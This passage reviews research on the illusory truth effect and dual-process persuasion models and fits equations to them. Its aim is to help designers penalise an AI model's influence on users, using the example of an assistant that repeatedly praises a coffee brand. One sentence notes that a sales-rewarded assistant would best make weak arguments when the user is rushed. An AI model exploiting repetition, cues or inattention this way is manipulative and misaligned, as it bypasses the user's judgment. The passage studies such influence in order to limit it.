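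Both accounts predict that paraphrasing a claim will also make it seem truer, which matters for an assistant that rarely uses the same sentence twice. The few experiments that have tested this agree. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, however, the effect is reliable only when people see easy and difficult statements together. If so, the effect depends on how familiar a claim is compared with the others around it, and a count of how often the user has heard it captures only part of that.

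### The average effect and its range

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which can indicate publication bias. Ye and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how the effect changes with a study's sampling error and extrapolating to a study with none. The corrected average is $g$ = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

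Uncorrected estimates are higher. A 2010 meta-analysis found about 0.5 for the same comparison of old and new statements, and the Truth Effect Database's *An overview of TED* gives 0.70 for studies that have shared their raw data. Ye and colleagues also excluded experiments that showed a statement more than once before the test, so 0.37 is the effect of a single earlier showing. If the standard deviation of people's average ratings is about 0.66, as it was for new statements in Hassan and Barber's experiments, an effect of 0.37 is roughly a quarter of a point on a six-point scale.

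For their calculation, Ye and colleagues had to assume the standard deviation for 136 of the 366 effects and the correlation between old and new ratings for 282. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) had found the same gaps in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* and concluded that nobody could validly meta-analyse the whole literature. Ye and colleagues tried low, middle and high values for the missing figures. The average stayed between 0.35 and 0.44, which is reassuring, but the estimates of how much the effect varies changed more.

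With the middle values, the true effects vary with a variance of 0.071 among results from the same study and 0.131 between studies. An approximate 95% prediction interval follows from these two components and the standard error of 0.036. (This is a calculation made here, and Ye and colleagues are not responsible for it.)

$$0.37 \pm 1.97\sqrt{0.071 + 0.131 + 0.036^2} \approx 0.37 \pm 0.89$$

The prediction interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.25, nearly thirteen times the width of the confidence interval. The average is well estimated from 366 effects, but the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. Another thousand studies of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but barely change the prediction interval.

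Some of this variation has known causes, which a designer who knows the setting can allow for. The features that Ye and colleagues coded account for about 37% of the variance between studies. Removing that share narrows the interval to about −0.4 to 1.15, still centred on the overall average. Some of the remaining variance may come from dividing effects by standard deviations that differ between studies. But the variance would have to shrink much more for the interval to exclude zero, so a designer can't be sure from the literature of even the direction of the effect in a new setting.

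### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The averages for different kinds of experiment, as Ye and colleagues report them, differ considerably.

| Feature of the experiment | Average $g$ | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| First task: judge the truth | 0.10 | 78 |
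| First task: something unrelated to truth | 0.42 | 213 |
| First task: just read or listen | 0.47 | 73 |
| No cue about truth at first exposure | 0.43 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement is true | 0.70 | 33 |
| Cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | 40 |

The result with the clearest practical use concerns people who judged each statement's truth when they first saw it. Their average effect was 0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero. One explanation is that judging truth makes people recall what they know, so they rely less on how easy the statement is to process. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same contrast with claims about invented products. The 527 people who only read the claims later rated them truer than new ones, while the 519 who rated the claims' truth on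 first reading later rated old and new claims about equally true. This protection seems to be short-lived, as Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it wore off after about two days.

When cues marked repeated statements as false, people on average rated them as less true than new ones. Feedback that a statement was wrong seemed to work best, while fact-checkers' labels had no reliable effect. Some of these comparisons rest on as few as two effect sizes. An assistant that mentions a rumour to correct it is therefore unlikely to spread belief in it if the correction is clear.

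The effect of a general warning is less certain. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites work in which the repetition effect was far larger when participants weren't told how many statements were true and how many were false. In the meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.34 with a warning before the first exposure and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not significant. This comparison is weak because, for 162 of the effects, the original papers didn't make clear whether there had been a warning.

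The effect of repetition did not detectably differ between true and false statements, between paraphrases and exact repetitions, or between online and laboratory studies. Repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.46 and in false ones by 0.33. The average effect was 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for exact repetitions, but only 16 effects came from paraphrases.

The row for opinions and marketing claims is probably the relevant one for the coffee drinker. Its average of 0.47 comes from twelve effects and has a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.73. She is also likely to hear the remark while thinking about breakfast, without judging whether it is true, and the effect tends to be strong under those conditions.

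### How belief grows with the number of repetitions

Anyone designing a penalty for an assistant that repeats itself every morning needs to know how repetitions after the first affect perceived truth. Hassan and Barber tested this in two online experiments. Participants read trivia statements in random order and rated how interesting each one was. A week later they rated the truth of those statements and of new ones, from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

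The first experiment showed statements up to nine times. New statements averaged 3.76, statements shown once 4.27, and statements shown nine times 4.69. In the second experiment, which went up to 27 showings, the averages were 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 after one showing, 4.78 after nine and 4.87 after 27. In both experiments a person's ratings correlated more strongly with the logarithm of the number of showings than with the number itself. This suggests the update rule

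$$b_n = b_0 + k\,\ln(1+n)$$

where $b_0$ is the belief before any repetition, $b_n$ is the belief after $n$ showings and $k$ is the strength of the effect. With $b_0$ fixed at the rating of new statements, the value of $k$ that best fits the averages is 0.42 in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second.

Suppose the coffee drinker starts at 3.6 on this scale for "this coffee is low in acid", and $k$ is 0.4. The first mention adds 0.4 × ln 2 = 0.28 points. Ten mentions add 0.96 in total and thirty add 1.37, which takes her to about 5.0. The thirtieth mention adds only 0.013, around a twentieth as much as the first. If the designer treats a rating of 1 as a probability of 0 and a rating of 6 as a probability of 1, her belief rises from 0.52 to 0.79. As in the earlier example about acid, that would raise her belief that the coffee is good for her by only about 0.03.

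The logarithm fits better than a straight line, but it misses an obvious feature of the data. The last column of the next table instead uses a rule of the same form as the mere-exposure rule, with each showing closing 54% of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 4.79.

| Showings | Average rating, second experiment | Logarithmic rule, $k$ = 0.40 | Rule with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
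| 1 | 4.26 | 3.92 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 | 4.56 | 4.79 |
| 18 | 4.72 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| 27 | 4.87 | 4.97 | 4.79 |

Half of the total rise comes from the first showing, which is more than a logarithm allows. The rule with a ceiling fits better, although it has one more number to adjust. Hassan and Barber compared the logarithm only with a straight line, but they also note that ratings appear to level off after nine showings. The two curves differ little within the range they tested, but after a year of daily mentions the logarithmic rule would take a user from 3.64 to 6.0, the top of the scale, while the rule with a ceiling would take her to 4.79.

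Calibrating the logarithmic rule on a single showing is even riskier, and a designer might well do it because most experiments have used only one. The rise from 3.64 to 4.26 implies $k$ = 0.89, which gives a predicted rating of 6.6 after 27 showings, above the scale's maximum of 6.

The samples were also small. Of the 153 people who agreed to take part in the first experiment, 51 finished and passed the checks, as did 57 of 151 in the second. Every statement was true trivia. Participants saw all the repetitions in a session of about an hour, whereas an assistant spreads its mentions over weeks, and *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* cites evidence that spaced repetitions have stronger effects. There is some direct evidence that repetition works in daily life. The Association for Psychological Science's *Repeated Exposure to News Headlines Makes Behavior Seem Less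 Unethical* describes a study in which 607 people received headlines about invented corporate misconduct by text message over 15 days. The repeated headlines seemed truer to them, and the misconduct seemed less unethical.

### How quickly the effect fades

Across studies, the effect of repetition is generally smaller after longer delays, but not consistently. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.46 when the test followed immediately, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 after two days to a week and 0.25 after more than a week. These figures come from different experiments with different materials, so they can't show how one person's belief changes over time.

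In *The Trajectory of Truth*, a registered report, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) followed 567 people for a month. Participants first sorted 64 trivia statements by topic. In each of four tests, they then rated the truth of 16 of these statements and 16 new ones on a seven-point scale. No statement appeared in more than one test. Old statements scored higher than new ones by 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. All four differences were statistically significant.

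This decline supports the fluency account, which predicts that the effect should shrink with time. It is evidence against an older idea that people forget where they read a statement and come to credit it to a better source, since the effect should then grow.

The effect faded quickly at first and then slowly, which rules out the simplest model, in which a constant fraction survives each day. About 57% of the effect survived the first day. At that rate, only 0.014 points would have been left after a week, but the actual figure was almost twenty times larger. A hand-built model therefore needs at least two rates of fading, or a curve that flattens out. A designer who extrapolated from only the first two days would badly underestimate how much of the effect lasts.

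The same figures cast some doubt on the size of $k$. After a week, one showing raised ratings by 0.27 points on Henderson and colleagues' seven-point scale, but by 0.51 and 0.62 points on the six-point scale in Hassan and Barber's two experiments. Differences in tasks and participants may explain part of the gap. Henderson and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight because their study had a fixed plan and about ten times as many people.

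### Differences between people

Henderson and colleagues found that 85% of their participants gave old statements a higher average truth rating than new ones. An impact penalty for one user depends on that user's own $k$, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can measure it.

Calio and colleagues measured the effect of repetition on perceived truth twice in the same people, about a week apart. In their first experiment, with 166 participants, the correlation between a person's two scores was 0.04. The second experiment, with 116 participants, compared each person's first and second ratings of the same statement, and the correlation was 0.12. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Scores on two halves of the same test were also barely correlated.

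Their measure is very noisy. In the first experiment, each score came from 20 old and 20 new statements, and single ratings of these statements had a standard deviation of about 1.36. Chance alone would give people's scores a standard deviation of about 0.43, more than twice the average effect of 0.19. The reported test statistic implies that the actual standard deviation was also about 0.43, so the apparent differences between people in that experiment could be almost entirely noise.

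De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, came to the opposite conclusion with more data. They collected 108,600 judgments from 543 people (200 each) over five sessions and found that the effect of repetition differed stably between people, from practically none to large. A person's liking for things that are easy to process modestly predicted these differences. The study found no evidence that repetition consistently makes some people more sceptical, although an earlier reanalysis of eight data sets, which Calio and colleagues describe, had concluded that such people exist.

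The Truth Effect Database supports the view that people really differ in how much repetition affects them. In its model of more than 570,000 ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, repetition adds 0.08 on average, and the effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 between people, or around half a point on a six-point scale. If Calio and colleagues' participants had differed that much, their scores would have had a spread of about 0.66 rather than 0.43, so the number of ratings can't fully explain the disagreement. Calio and colleagues see no obvious explanation, but they note that De Keersmaecker and colleagues tested people very soon after the first reading. In the database, differences between people are somewhat larger on the same day than later.

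A designer should assume that $k$ varies between users and that a short questionnaire will not reveal a given user's value. A few hundred ratings might, but the experiments on first exposure show that asking someone to judge the truth of claims as they come up also changes the effect of repetition. The user model would therefore describe a person who had become more careful because of the measurement.

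### Whether knowledge protects

The psychologist Lisa Fazio has found that repetition makes statements seem truer whatever people's age or prior knowledge, and that children use repetition as a sign of truth by the age of five, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020). Her work challenges an assumption among researchers, who usually choose statements that participants can't check from memory because they expect that repetition won't sway anyone who knows the answer. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which repetition made people more inclined to believe that the leopard is the fastest land animal, even though they knew it isn't. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) also describe the effect as persisting when statements contradict prior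 knowledge.

Strong opinions don't seem to prevent repetition from making claims seem truer either. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed people who accept climate science a set of claims for and against it. Seeing a sceptical claim once before raised its truth rating by 0.48 points on a six-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.63 in the second. Ratings of claims that agreed with climate science rose by 0.73 and 0.74. The difference between the two kinds of claim was not significant, but with 47 and 110 participants the experiments could easily have missed a moderate one. The sceptical claims also started at around 3, only slightly on the "false" side of the scale, so participants did not firmly reject them to begin with.

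Some evidence suggests that repetition does not always make statements seem truer. Calio and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which knowledge protected older adults, but not younger ones, from the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook use a simulation and a preregistered experiment to dispute that last point.

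Part of this dispute may come from the scale of measurement. In the Truth Effect Database's yes-or-no data, repetition multiplies the odds that a person will call a statement true by 1.79. That would raise acceptance from 50% to 64%, but from 1% to only 1.8%, a change few experiments could detect. So repetition could have a constant effect on the odds and still appear to have no effect on absurd claims. A designer who wants one rule for all claims would do better to apply the logarithmic term to the log odds than to the rating. This would also keep the predicted belief between 0 and 1.

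Knowledge seems to protect people less against repetition when they don't call it to mind. Hassan and Barber describe experiments in which people checked statements as they first read them, and the effect of repetition shrank when they knew enough to check them. A user model would need to represent how carefully the user was reading as well as what she knows.

### Repetition that looks like persuasion

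In most of these experiments, nobody seems to be promoting the statements, and people may react differently when they notice that a speaker keeps repeating a point. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback in which participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty appeared in it one, three, five or seven times. A statistical model of the answers suggested two opposing effects. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them. They trusted the speaker less as a result, which lowered their belief in the claim.

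Knowing that a claim is an advertisement does not seem to be enough to produce this resistance. In Bell and colleagues' first experiment, labels identified some product claims as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. One repetition made both kinds seem truer, and the small difference between them was not significant. Whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of what people read also made no difference. But each claim appeared only once before the test and concerned a different invented brand, so participants had little reason to feel that anyone was insisting on a claim.

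The coffee drinker's situation is closer to the interview, since one speaker makes the same favourable remark about the same brand every morning. If she begins to suspect a motive, her belief in the claim could level off or fall, and so could her trust in the assistant's other statements. The logarithmic rule can't represent this, because with a positive $k$ every mention raises belief. A designer could add a second state variable for suspicion that grows with conspicuous repetition and subtracts from belief. But Koch and Zerback's study used one statement and at most seven repetitions in a single article, too little to estimate how quickly suspicion grows over weeks of conversation or whether it fades between mentions.

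## Dual-process theories of persuasion by argument and by cue

When the assistant remarks that a coffee is low in acid, the coffee drinker might consider whether acid has ever bothered her, or she might accept the remark without thinking because the assistant is usually right. Dual-process theories of persuasion treat these as different ways for an attitude to change. They give a user model a variable for how much the user thinks about what she reads, which the earlier rules lacked. The research on repeated statements already suggested that this variable was needed, since repetition had little effect on people who judged each statement's truth when they first saw it.

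### The elaboration likelihood model and its rivals

The best-known theory of this kind is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the early 1980s. Elaboration is the amount of issue-relevant thinking a person gives to a message. People elaborate when they are both motivated and able to. They are more motivated when the issue affects them personally or when they are the kind of person who enjoys thinking. Their ability depends on knowledge, time and freedom from distraction.

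People who think hard about a message respond mainly to the quality of its arguments, while those who think little respond to cues, which are features other than the arguments that can change an attitude with little thought, such as the source's expertise. Petty and Cacioppo call these the central and peripheral routes to persuasion, but they describe a continuum between them. As elaboration (thinking about the message) increases, arguments matter more and cues matter less.

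In a 1983 experiment by Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and David Schumann, students looked through a booklet of advertisements that included one for an invented brand of razor. Some expected to choose a razor as a gift afterwards, which gave them a reason to read that advertisement carefully. The quality of its arguments had more effect on these students' attitudes toward the razor than on the other students' attitudes. Whether the advertisement showed famous athletes or ordinary people had more effect on the students who did not expect to choose a razor.

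A single feature of a message can play several roles. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* describes how a source's expertise can act as a cue for someone who is barely paying attention but bias how an attentive reader interprets the arguments. Expertise can also affect how closely people read. *Source Credibility and Persuasion* adds that a credible source can make people more confident in their own thoughts about a message, and that the result may depend on whether the message agrees with their existing view.

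Petty and Cacioppo also claim that attitude changes last longer when they come from thinking about arguments than when they come from cues. If so, a user model needs a separate decay rate for each kind of change.

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes many of the same predictions but differs in two ways that matter for an equation. It allows people to use arguments and cues at the same time, so more attention to one need not mean less to the other. In the model, people also stop thinking once they are as confident in their judgment as they want to be. If "experts are usually right" makes the coffee drinker confident enough to choose a coffee, she stops there, though she might want more confidence to choose a medicine.

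In Arie Kruglanski's unimodel, persuasion by argument and persuasion by cue are the same process. An argument and a source's expertise are both evidence, much as they would be under Bayes' rule, and people use whatever evidence seems relevant and is easy enough to process. In typical experiments the arguments take up a page and the information about the source takes up a line, which would explain why inattentive readers use only the information about the source. On this view, a long account of someone's qualifications would take as much effort to process as a long argument, and a one-line argument would take as little as a cue.

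### A minimal equation

Petty and Cacioppo stated their theory in words. The simplest equation for the trade-off between arguments and cues is

$$\Delta a = e\,A + (1-e)\,C$$

where $\Delta a$ is the change in attitude after one message and $e$ is elaboration, from 0 to 1 (it has nothing to do with the $e_t$ in the coffee equation). $A$ is the change that the arguments would produce in someone who considered nothing else, and $C$ is the change that the cue would produce in someone who relied on it completely.

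Suppose the coffee drinker is rushed on weekdays ($e$ = 0.2) and has time to think on Saturdays ($e$ = 0.8). She trusts the assistant, so $C$ is 0.8 points on the 7-point scale. The table shows the predicted change for a weak argument worth 0.2 points and a strong one worth 1.0.

| Argument | Weekday, $e$ = 0.2 | Saturday, $e$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, $A$ = 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Strong, $A$ = 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

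A better argument adds 0.64 points on Saturday but only 0.16 on a weekday. Most tests of the theory look for this pattern, an interaction between elaboration and argument quality. With a bad argument that puts her off the coffee ($A$ = −0.4), her rating falls by 0.16 on Saturday but still rises by 0.56 on a weekday. An assistant rewarded for sales would therefore do best to make its bad arguments when she is in a hurry.

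In this equation, raising the elaboration $e$ by 0.1 changes the prediction by a tenth of $A - C$, so a designer needs to know $e$ only when the argument and the cue differ in strength. With the weak argument, a designer who mistook a weekday for a Saturday would predict a change of 0.32 instead of 0.68 and, at $\lambda$ = 0.5, set the penalty at 0.16 instead of 0.34.

A designer might reasonably want to penalize changes that come from cues more than those that come from good arguments. The equation makes this possible because it separates the two. On a weekday, 0.64 of the 0.68 points come from trust in the assistant and 0.04 from the argument. But this split depends entirely on $e$, which nobody observes directly.

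The rival theories need different weights. A version of the heuristic-systematic model would be

$$\Delta a = w_A\,A + w_C\,C$$

where $w_A$ and $w_C$ don't have to add up to one. If both are 0.8 on Saturday, the strong argument from the trusted assistant adds 1.44 points instead of 0.96. The unimodel could use the same equation, but each weight would depend on how relevant and how easy to process that piece of information was, whether it concerned the coffee or the source.

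Published computational versions exist too. Hans-Joachim Mosler and colleagues turned the elaboration likelihood model into a computer simulation in 2001. *Opinion Dynamics Model with Bounded Confidence and the Sleeper Effect* adds one finding about persistence to a standard model of how opinions spread. In the standard model, a person with opinion $x_i$ who meets someone with opinion $x_j$ moves as follows:

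$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + \mu\,(x_j^t - x_i^t) \quad \text{if } |x_i^t - x_j^t| \le \varepsilon$$

If the gap is wider than $\varepsilon$, opinions don't change. With $\mu$ = 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, someone at 0.30 moves to 0.34 after meeting a person at 0.50 but stays at 0.30 after meeting a person at 0.60. This is the mere-exposure rule with a cut-off, and it has no term for the quality of an argument or for how much anyone thinks about it. A designer could use a rule of the same form, but would still need experiments to estimate the weights on arguments and cues.

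### Do people who like thinking respond more to good arguments?

Need for cognition is the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thinking, and researchers measure it with a questionnaire. If people who score high think more about the arguments they read, argument strength should affect them more. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested this in 1983 with a little over 110 students from the top and bottom thirds of the scale. The students read strong or weak arguments for introducing a comprehensive exam at their university, then rated the arguments and said how much the arguments had persuaded them. Strong arguments did much better overall, and the gap was larger among students high in need for cognition.

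*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated a version of this experiment with 2,365 participants at 20 North American sites. Strong arguments were again more persuasive than weak ones, but the interaction was not significant overall ($p$ = .720) or at any individual site.

Three differences between the two studies seem unlikely to explain the result. The 1983 study used only the extremes of the scale, but an analysis of the top and bottom thirds in the new data also found no interaction. The new study measured need for cognition with six items instead of 34, which lowered the scale's reliability from 0.87 to 0.67. By the usual formula, that would shrink an interaction by about 12%, far too little to remove it. The gap between strong and weak arguments was also much smaller than in 1983, which might have left less room for an interaction, but sites with a larger gap tended,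 if anything, to show a weaker interaction.

Petty and Cacioppo replied that the procedure had other limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of these and found the interaction with a revised procedure but not with the one from Many Labs 3. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then repeated that comparison in nine places with 1,219 people. The revised procedure produced the interaction again, with an $f^2$ of 0.025, so the interaction explained about one fortieth as much variance as the analysis left unexplained. This effect was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues' estimate.

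The next table roughly converts the reported statistics to a common scale so the results are easier to compare. The last column shows how much the gap between strong and weak arguments grows, in units of $d$, when need for cognition rises by one standard deviation.

| Study | Gap between strong and weak arguments ($d$) | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 original | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Many Labs 3 | 0.37 | 0.01 (0 to 0.09) |
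| Nine-site follow-up, revised procedure | not reported | 0.32 (0.15 to 0.47) |

A growth of 0.32 would be important for a user model, even though an $f^2$ of 0.025 sounds small. If the average gap were 0.37, argument quality would have almost no effect on someone one standard deviation below the mean ($d$ = 0.05) and a fairly large effect on someone one standard deviation above it ($d$ = 0.69). With the highest value in the Many Labs 3 interval, the two effects would be 0.28 and 0.46.

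The two intervals do not overlap, so the procedure might explain the difference. But when Ebersole and colleagues compared the two procedures directly, they found no reliable advantage for the revised one ($p$ = .135). This doesn't show that the procedures are equivalent, because detecting a difference between two interactions takes far more people than detecting one interaction. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised procedure, with large samples. *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists only one replication of the 1983 study, Many Labs 3, with a mixed outcome.

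Other evidence is mixed. Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of experiments on argument quality found that, on average, it mattered more when people had the motivation and ability to think. However, selective publication could have inflated that average. In *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics* (2019), Yeager and colleagues used representative samples of US adults to test the interaction between argument quality and need for cognition, along with six other classic findings. They replicated the other six but not this one. In 2015, Gayle Kerr and colleagues reported that they had repeated the razor experiment in three countries and could not reproduce its results.

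People who think more probably respond more to argument quality, at least under some conditions, but a designer can't get the size of the difference from these studies. Even the main effect of argument quality is hard to use. Many Labs 3 asked people five questions about the article and averaged the answers into a rating of its arguments, but someone can think one case for an exam is better than another and still oppose the exam. The study also compared strong arguments with weak ones, whereas a designer setting a penalty needs to know the difference between an argument and no argument.

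### How much a credible source adds

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, pooled experiments that gave people the same message from a credible or a non-credible source. The experiments measured attitudes at least twice, the second time about two weeks later on average. Across 53 data sets with 4,502 participants, the credible source's advantage was $d$ = 0.35 immediately and 0.21 later.

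Like most dual-process theorists, Petty and Cacioppo predict that people with less knowledge will rely more on the source. Kumkale and colleagues found that this was true only when people had no prior attitude, as with an invented product or a dispute between unfamiliar countries.

| Audience | Credibility effect at once ($d$) | Later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
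| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The immediate difference between 0.75 and 0.46 was significant, but the one between 0.33 and 0.24 was not. Similarly, among people without a prior attitude, the effect of credibility was 0.78 when they heard the message once and 0.53 when they heard it several times, though this difference just missed significance. Personal relevance did not detectably change the immediate effect in either group, but only two data sets combined high relevance with no prior attitude.

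These findings bear on an old dispute. In 1993 the communication researchers Mark Hamilton, John Hunter and Franklin Boster argued that cues persuade people only when they are forming an attitude, not when they are changing one. Petty and colleagues replied that prior attitudes should not change the effect of credibility. Both positions look too strong, because credibility still had some effect on people with prior attitudes, but the effect was smaller and depended little on their ability to think about the message. Kumkale and colleagues suggest that an existing attitude gives people a ready basis for judgment, so they need the source less. This fits the heuristic-systematic model's idea that people stop processing information once they are confident enough.

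In a user model, then, the weight on a cue has to depend on whether the user already has an opinion, and can't simply be $1 - e$. The coffee drinker has no opinion of a brand she has never heard of, so the assistant's credibility could matter a lot at first and less as she gets to know the coffee. The evidence for this is correlational, though, because nobody randomly assigned people to have prior attitudes. The researchers inferred those attitudes from the topics of old experiments, the earliest from 1951.

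The figure of 0.75, or about 1.1 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, compares a credible source with one that people distrust, so it is the wrong value of $C$ for a new brand. A related meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, found that messages from explicitly credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no information about the source. People seem to assume that a source is credible unless they have a reason to doubt it. Much of the difference therefore comes from distrusted sources being less persuasive, and an assistant that describes itself as an expert might gain very little.

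*How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* pooled 18 experiments with 14,188 people and found that credibility cues made information seem more credible ($g$ = 0.31). Cues about the source had larger effects than signs of other users' approval. This newer evidence has a different limitation, because it doesn't show how much people's attitudes to the topic changed. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes one experiment that did measure attitudes. A made-up article about superfoods changed them more when it appeared to come from a highly credible German news site than from a less credible one.

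### Do thoughtful changes last longer?

The second column of figures in the last table seems to support Petty and Cacioppo's claim about persistence. The effect of credibility fell most, by about 0.4, among people who had neither an attitude nor much knowledge, and so had little besides the source to judge by. In studies that gave no information about a message's source, attitudes fell back by only 0.07, and the interval included zero. Kumkale and colleagues conclude that people in the first group had used the source as a shortcut, and that its effect faded because they had done little thinking.

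The contrast is weaker in relative terms, which a user model with a daily survival rate $\rho$ would need. The credibility effect shrank by 53% in the group with the steepest decline and by between 33% and 42% in the other three. A larger effect can drop more in absolute terms while fading at the same rate.

That steep decline also can't be converted into a rate per day, because it is an average over very different delays. In seven of the 16 data sets behind it, the "later" test took place on the same day as the first, while in others it came up to seven weeks afterwards.

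Still, the direction of the claim is plausible, and adding it to the minimal equation changes the predictions noticeably. Suppose, for illustration, that after two weeks 90% of the change from arguments remains but only 50% of the change from cues. With the strong argument, the coffee drinker's rating rises by 0.84 points on a weekday and 0.96 on a Saturday. After two weeks, 0.50 and 0.80 points remain. A designer who measured only the immediate effect would set nearly the same penalty for both days.

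A penalty based on how long a change lasts would therefore be higher for the Saturday conversation, in which the user thought carefully about a good argument. If the penalty is meant to discourage influence that bypasses the user's judgment, duration alone is a poor measure of that influence.

Persuasion can also grow with time. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues showed US soldiers an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between those who had seen it and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people initially discount a message because of something that accompanies it, such as a distrusted source or a disclaimer. Later they remember the arguments but no longer connect them with the reason for doubt.

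The minimal equation produces this effect if cues fade faster than arguments. Suppose the arguments are worth 0.6 points, a disclaimer is worth −0.6 and $e$ is 0.5. The two cancel out, so the immediate change is zero. After two weeks, with the same survival figures as before, 0.27 points remain from the arguments and −0.15 from the disclaimer, so the user's attitude has risen by 0.12, which a penalty based on the immediate change would not include.

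Kumkale and Albarracín tested how general the effect is with 72 data sets, most of which compared attitudes soon after a message with attitudes days or weeks later. People who had a reason to discount the message moved towards its position by an average of 0.08 standard deviations over time, but so did people who had received no message. People who had heard the message from a credible source moved back away from its position by 0.21 standard deviations.

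Persuasion grew by about 0.25 when the reason for doubt came after the arguments and people had the knowledge, motivation or repeated exposure to think about them. This was significantly more than in the groups with no message. It fits Petty and Cacioppo's account, since these people had already thought through the arguments when the doubt arose. Disclaimers produced a larger rise than distrusted sources (0.22 against 0.02), but the disclaimers always came last, so their position may explain part of the difference.

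A typical study behind these averages had 27 people in the group that received a reason for doubt, too few to detect an effect of 0.20 reliably. In one experiment, persuasion rose by 0.61 among people with a high need for cognition and fell by 0.17 among those with a low need, but both intervals included zero.

When an assistant ends a recommendation with a note that the brand is a sponsor, a user who has considered the arguments carefully may be influenced by them for longer than by the note. *Source memory for advertisements* reports a similar effect for product claims. People rated claims as less credible when they were labeled as advertising than when they were labeled as results from a trustworthy testing organization, but the label made much less difference at a later test. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* likewise found that warnings on fake news helped only briefly. Putting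 the sponsorship note first would probably be safer, since the sleeper effect did not appear when the reason for doubt came before the message.

Some findings conflict with the idea that attitude changes based on cues fade while those based on arguments last. Albarracín and Kumkale (2016) describe a different sleeper effect, in which weak messages from credible communicators become more persuasive over time. On the simplest reading of the elaboration likelihood model, a change that rests on a credible source and poor arguments should disappear quickly. Across 20 experiments, Coppock (2016) found small changes in political attitudes, most of which lasted at least ten days, but a change can last that long without having come from careful thought.

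The evidence therefore supports separate fading rates for arguments and cues as a reasonable modelling assumption. It doesn't provide reliable values for either rate, so a penalty that depended on them would need new measurements over several weeks.

### Are strong arguments just the ones that persuade?

Critics have long objected that the elaboration likelihood model defines argument strength circularly. Researchers usually choose their arguments by testing them on a separate group. As *Relationships among Trust in Messages, Risk Perception, and Risk Reduction Preferences* explains, Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong message as one that evokes mostly favourable thoughts and a weak one as one that evokes mostly unfavourable thoughts. The later finding that strong messages are more persuasive therefore follows largely from the definition.

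Petty and Cacioppo reply that the theory doesn't try to explain what makes an argument strong. It predicts when the difference between strong and weak arguments will matter, which the pretest alone doesn't determine. Many Labs 3 gives this reply some support because it failed to find the predicted interaction, and a prediction that was true by definition could not have failed.

The reply keeps the theory from being circular but doesn't help a designer much. The user model needs a value for $A$ before the assistant speaks, and the assistant may write a new argument for every user. Pretesting each argument on other people would be impractical, so the designer would need a second model to predict how persuasive a new argument will be. The elaboration likelihood model doesn't explain how to build one. A pretest on the general public might also give the wrong value for this user. "Low in acid"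 could be a strong argument for someone with heartburn and a weak one for the coffee drinker.

### Can the theory explain any result?

The other common objection is that a variable with several roles can explain any outcome. If an expert source increases persuasion, researchers can say that expertise was a cue, and if it decreases persuasion, they can say that expertise made people read more closely and notice that the arguments were bad.

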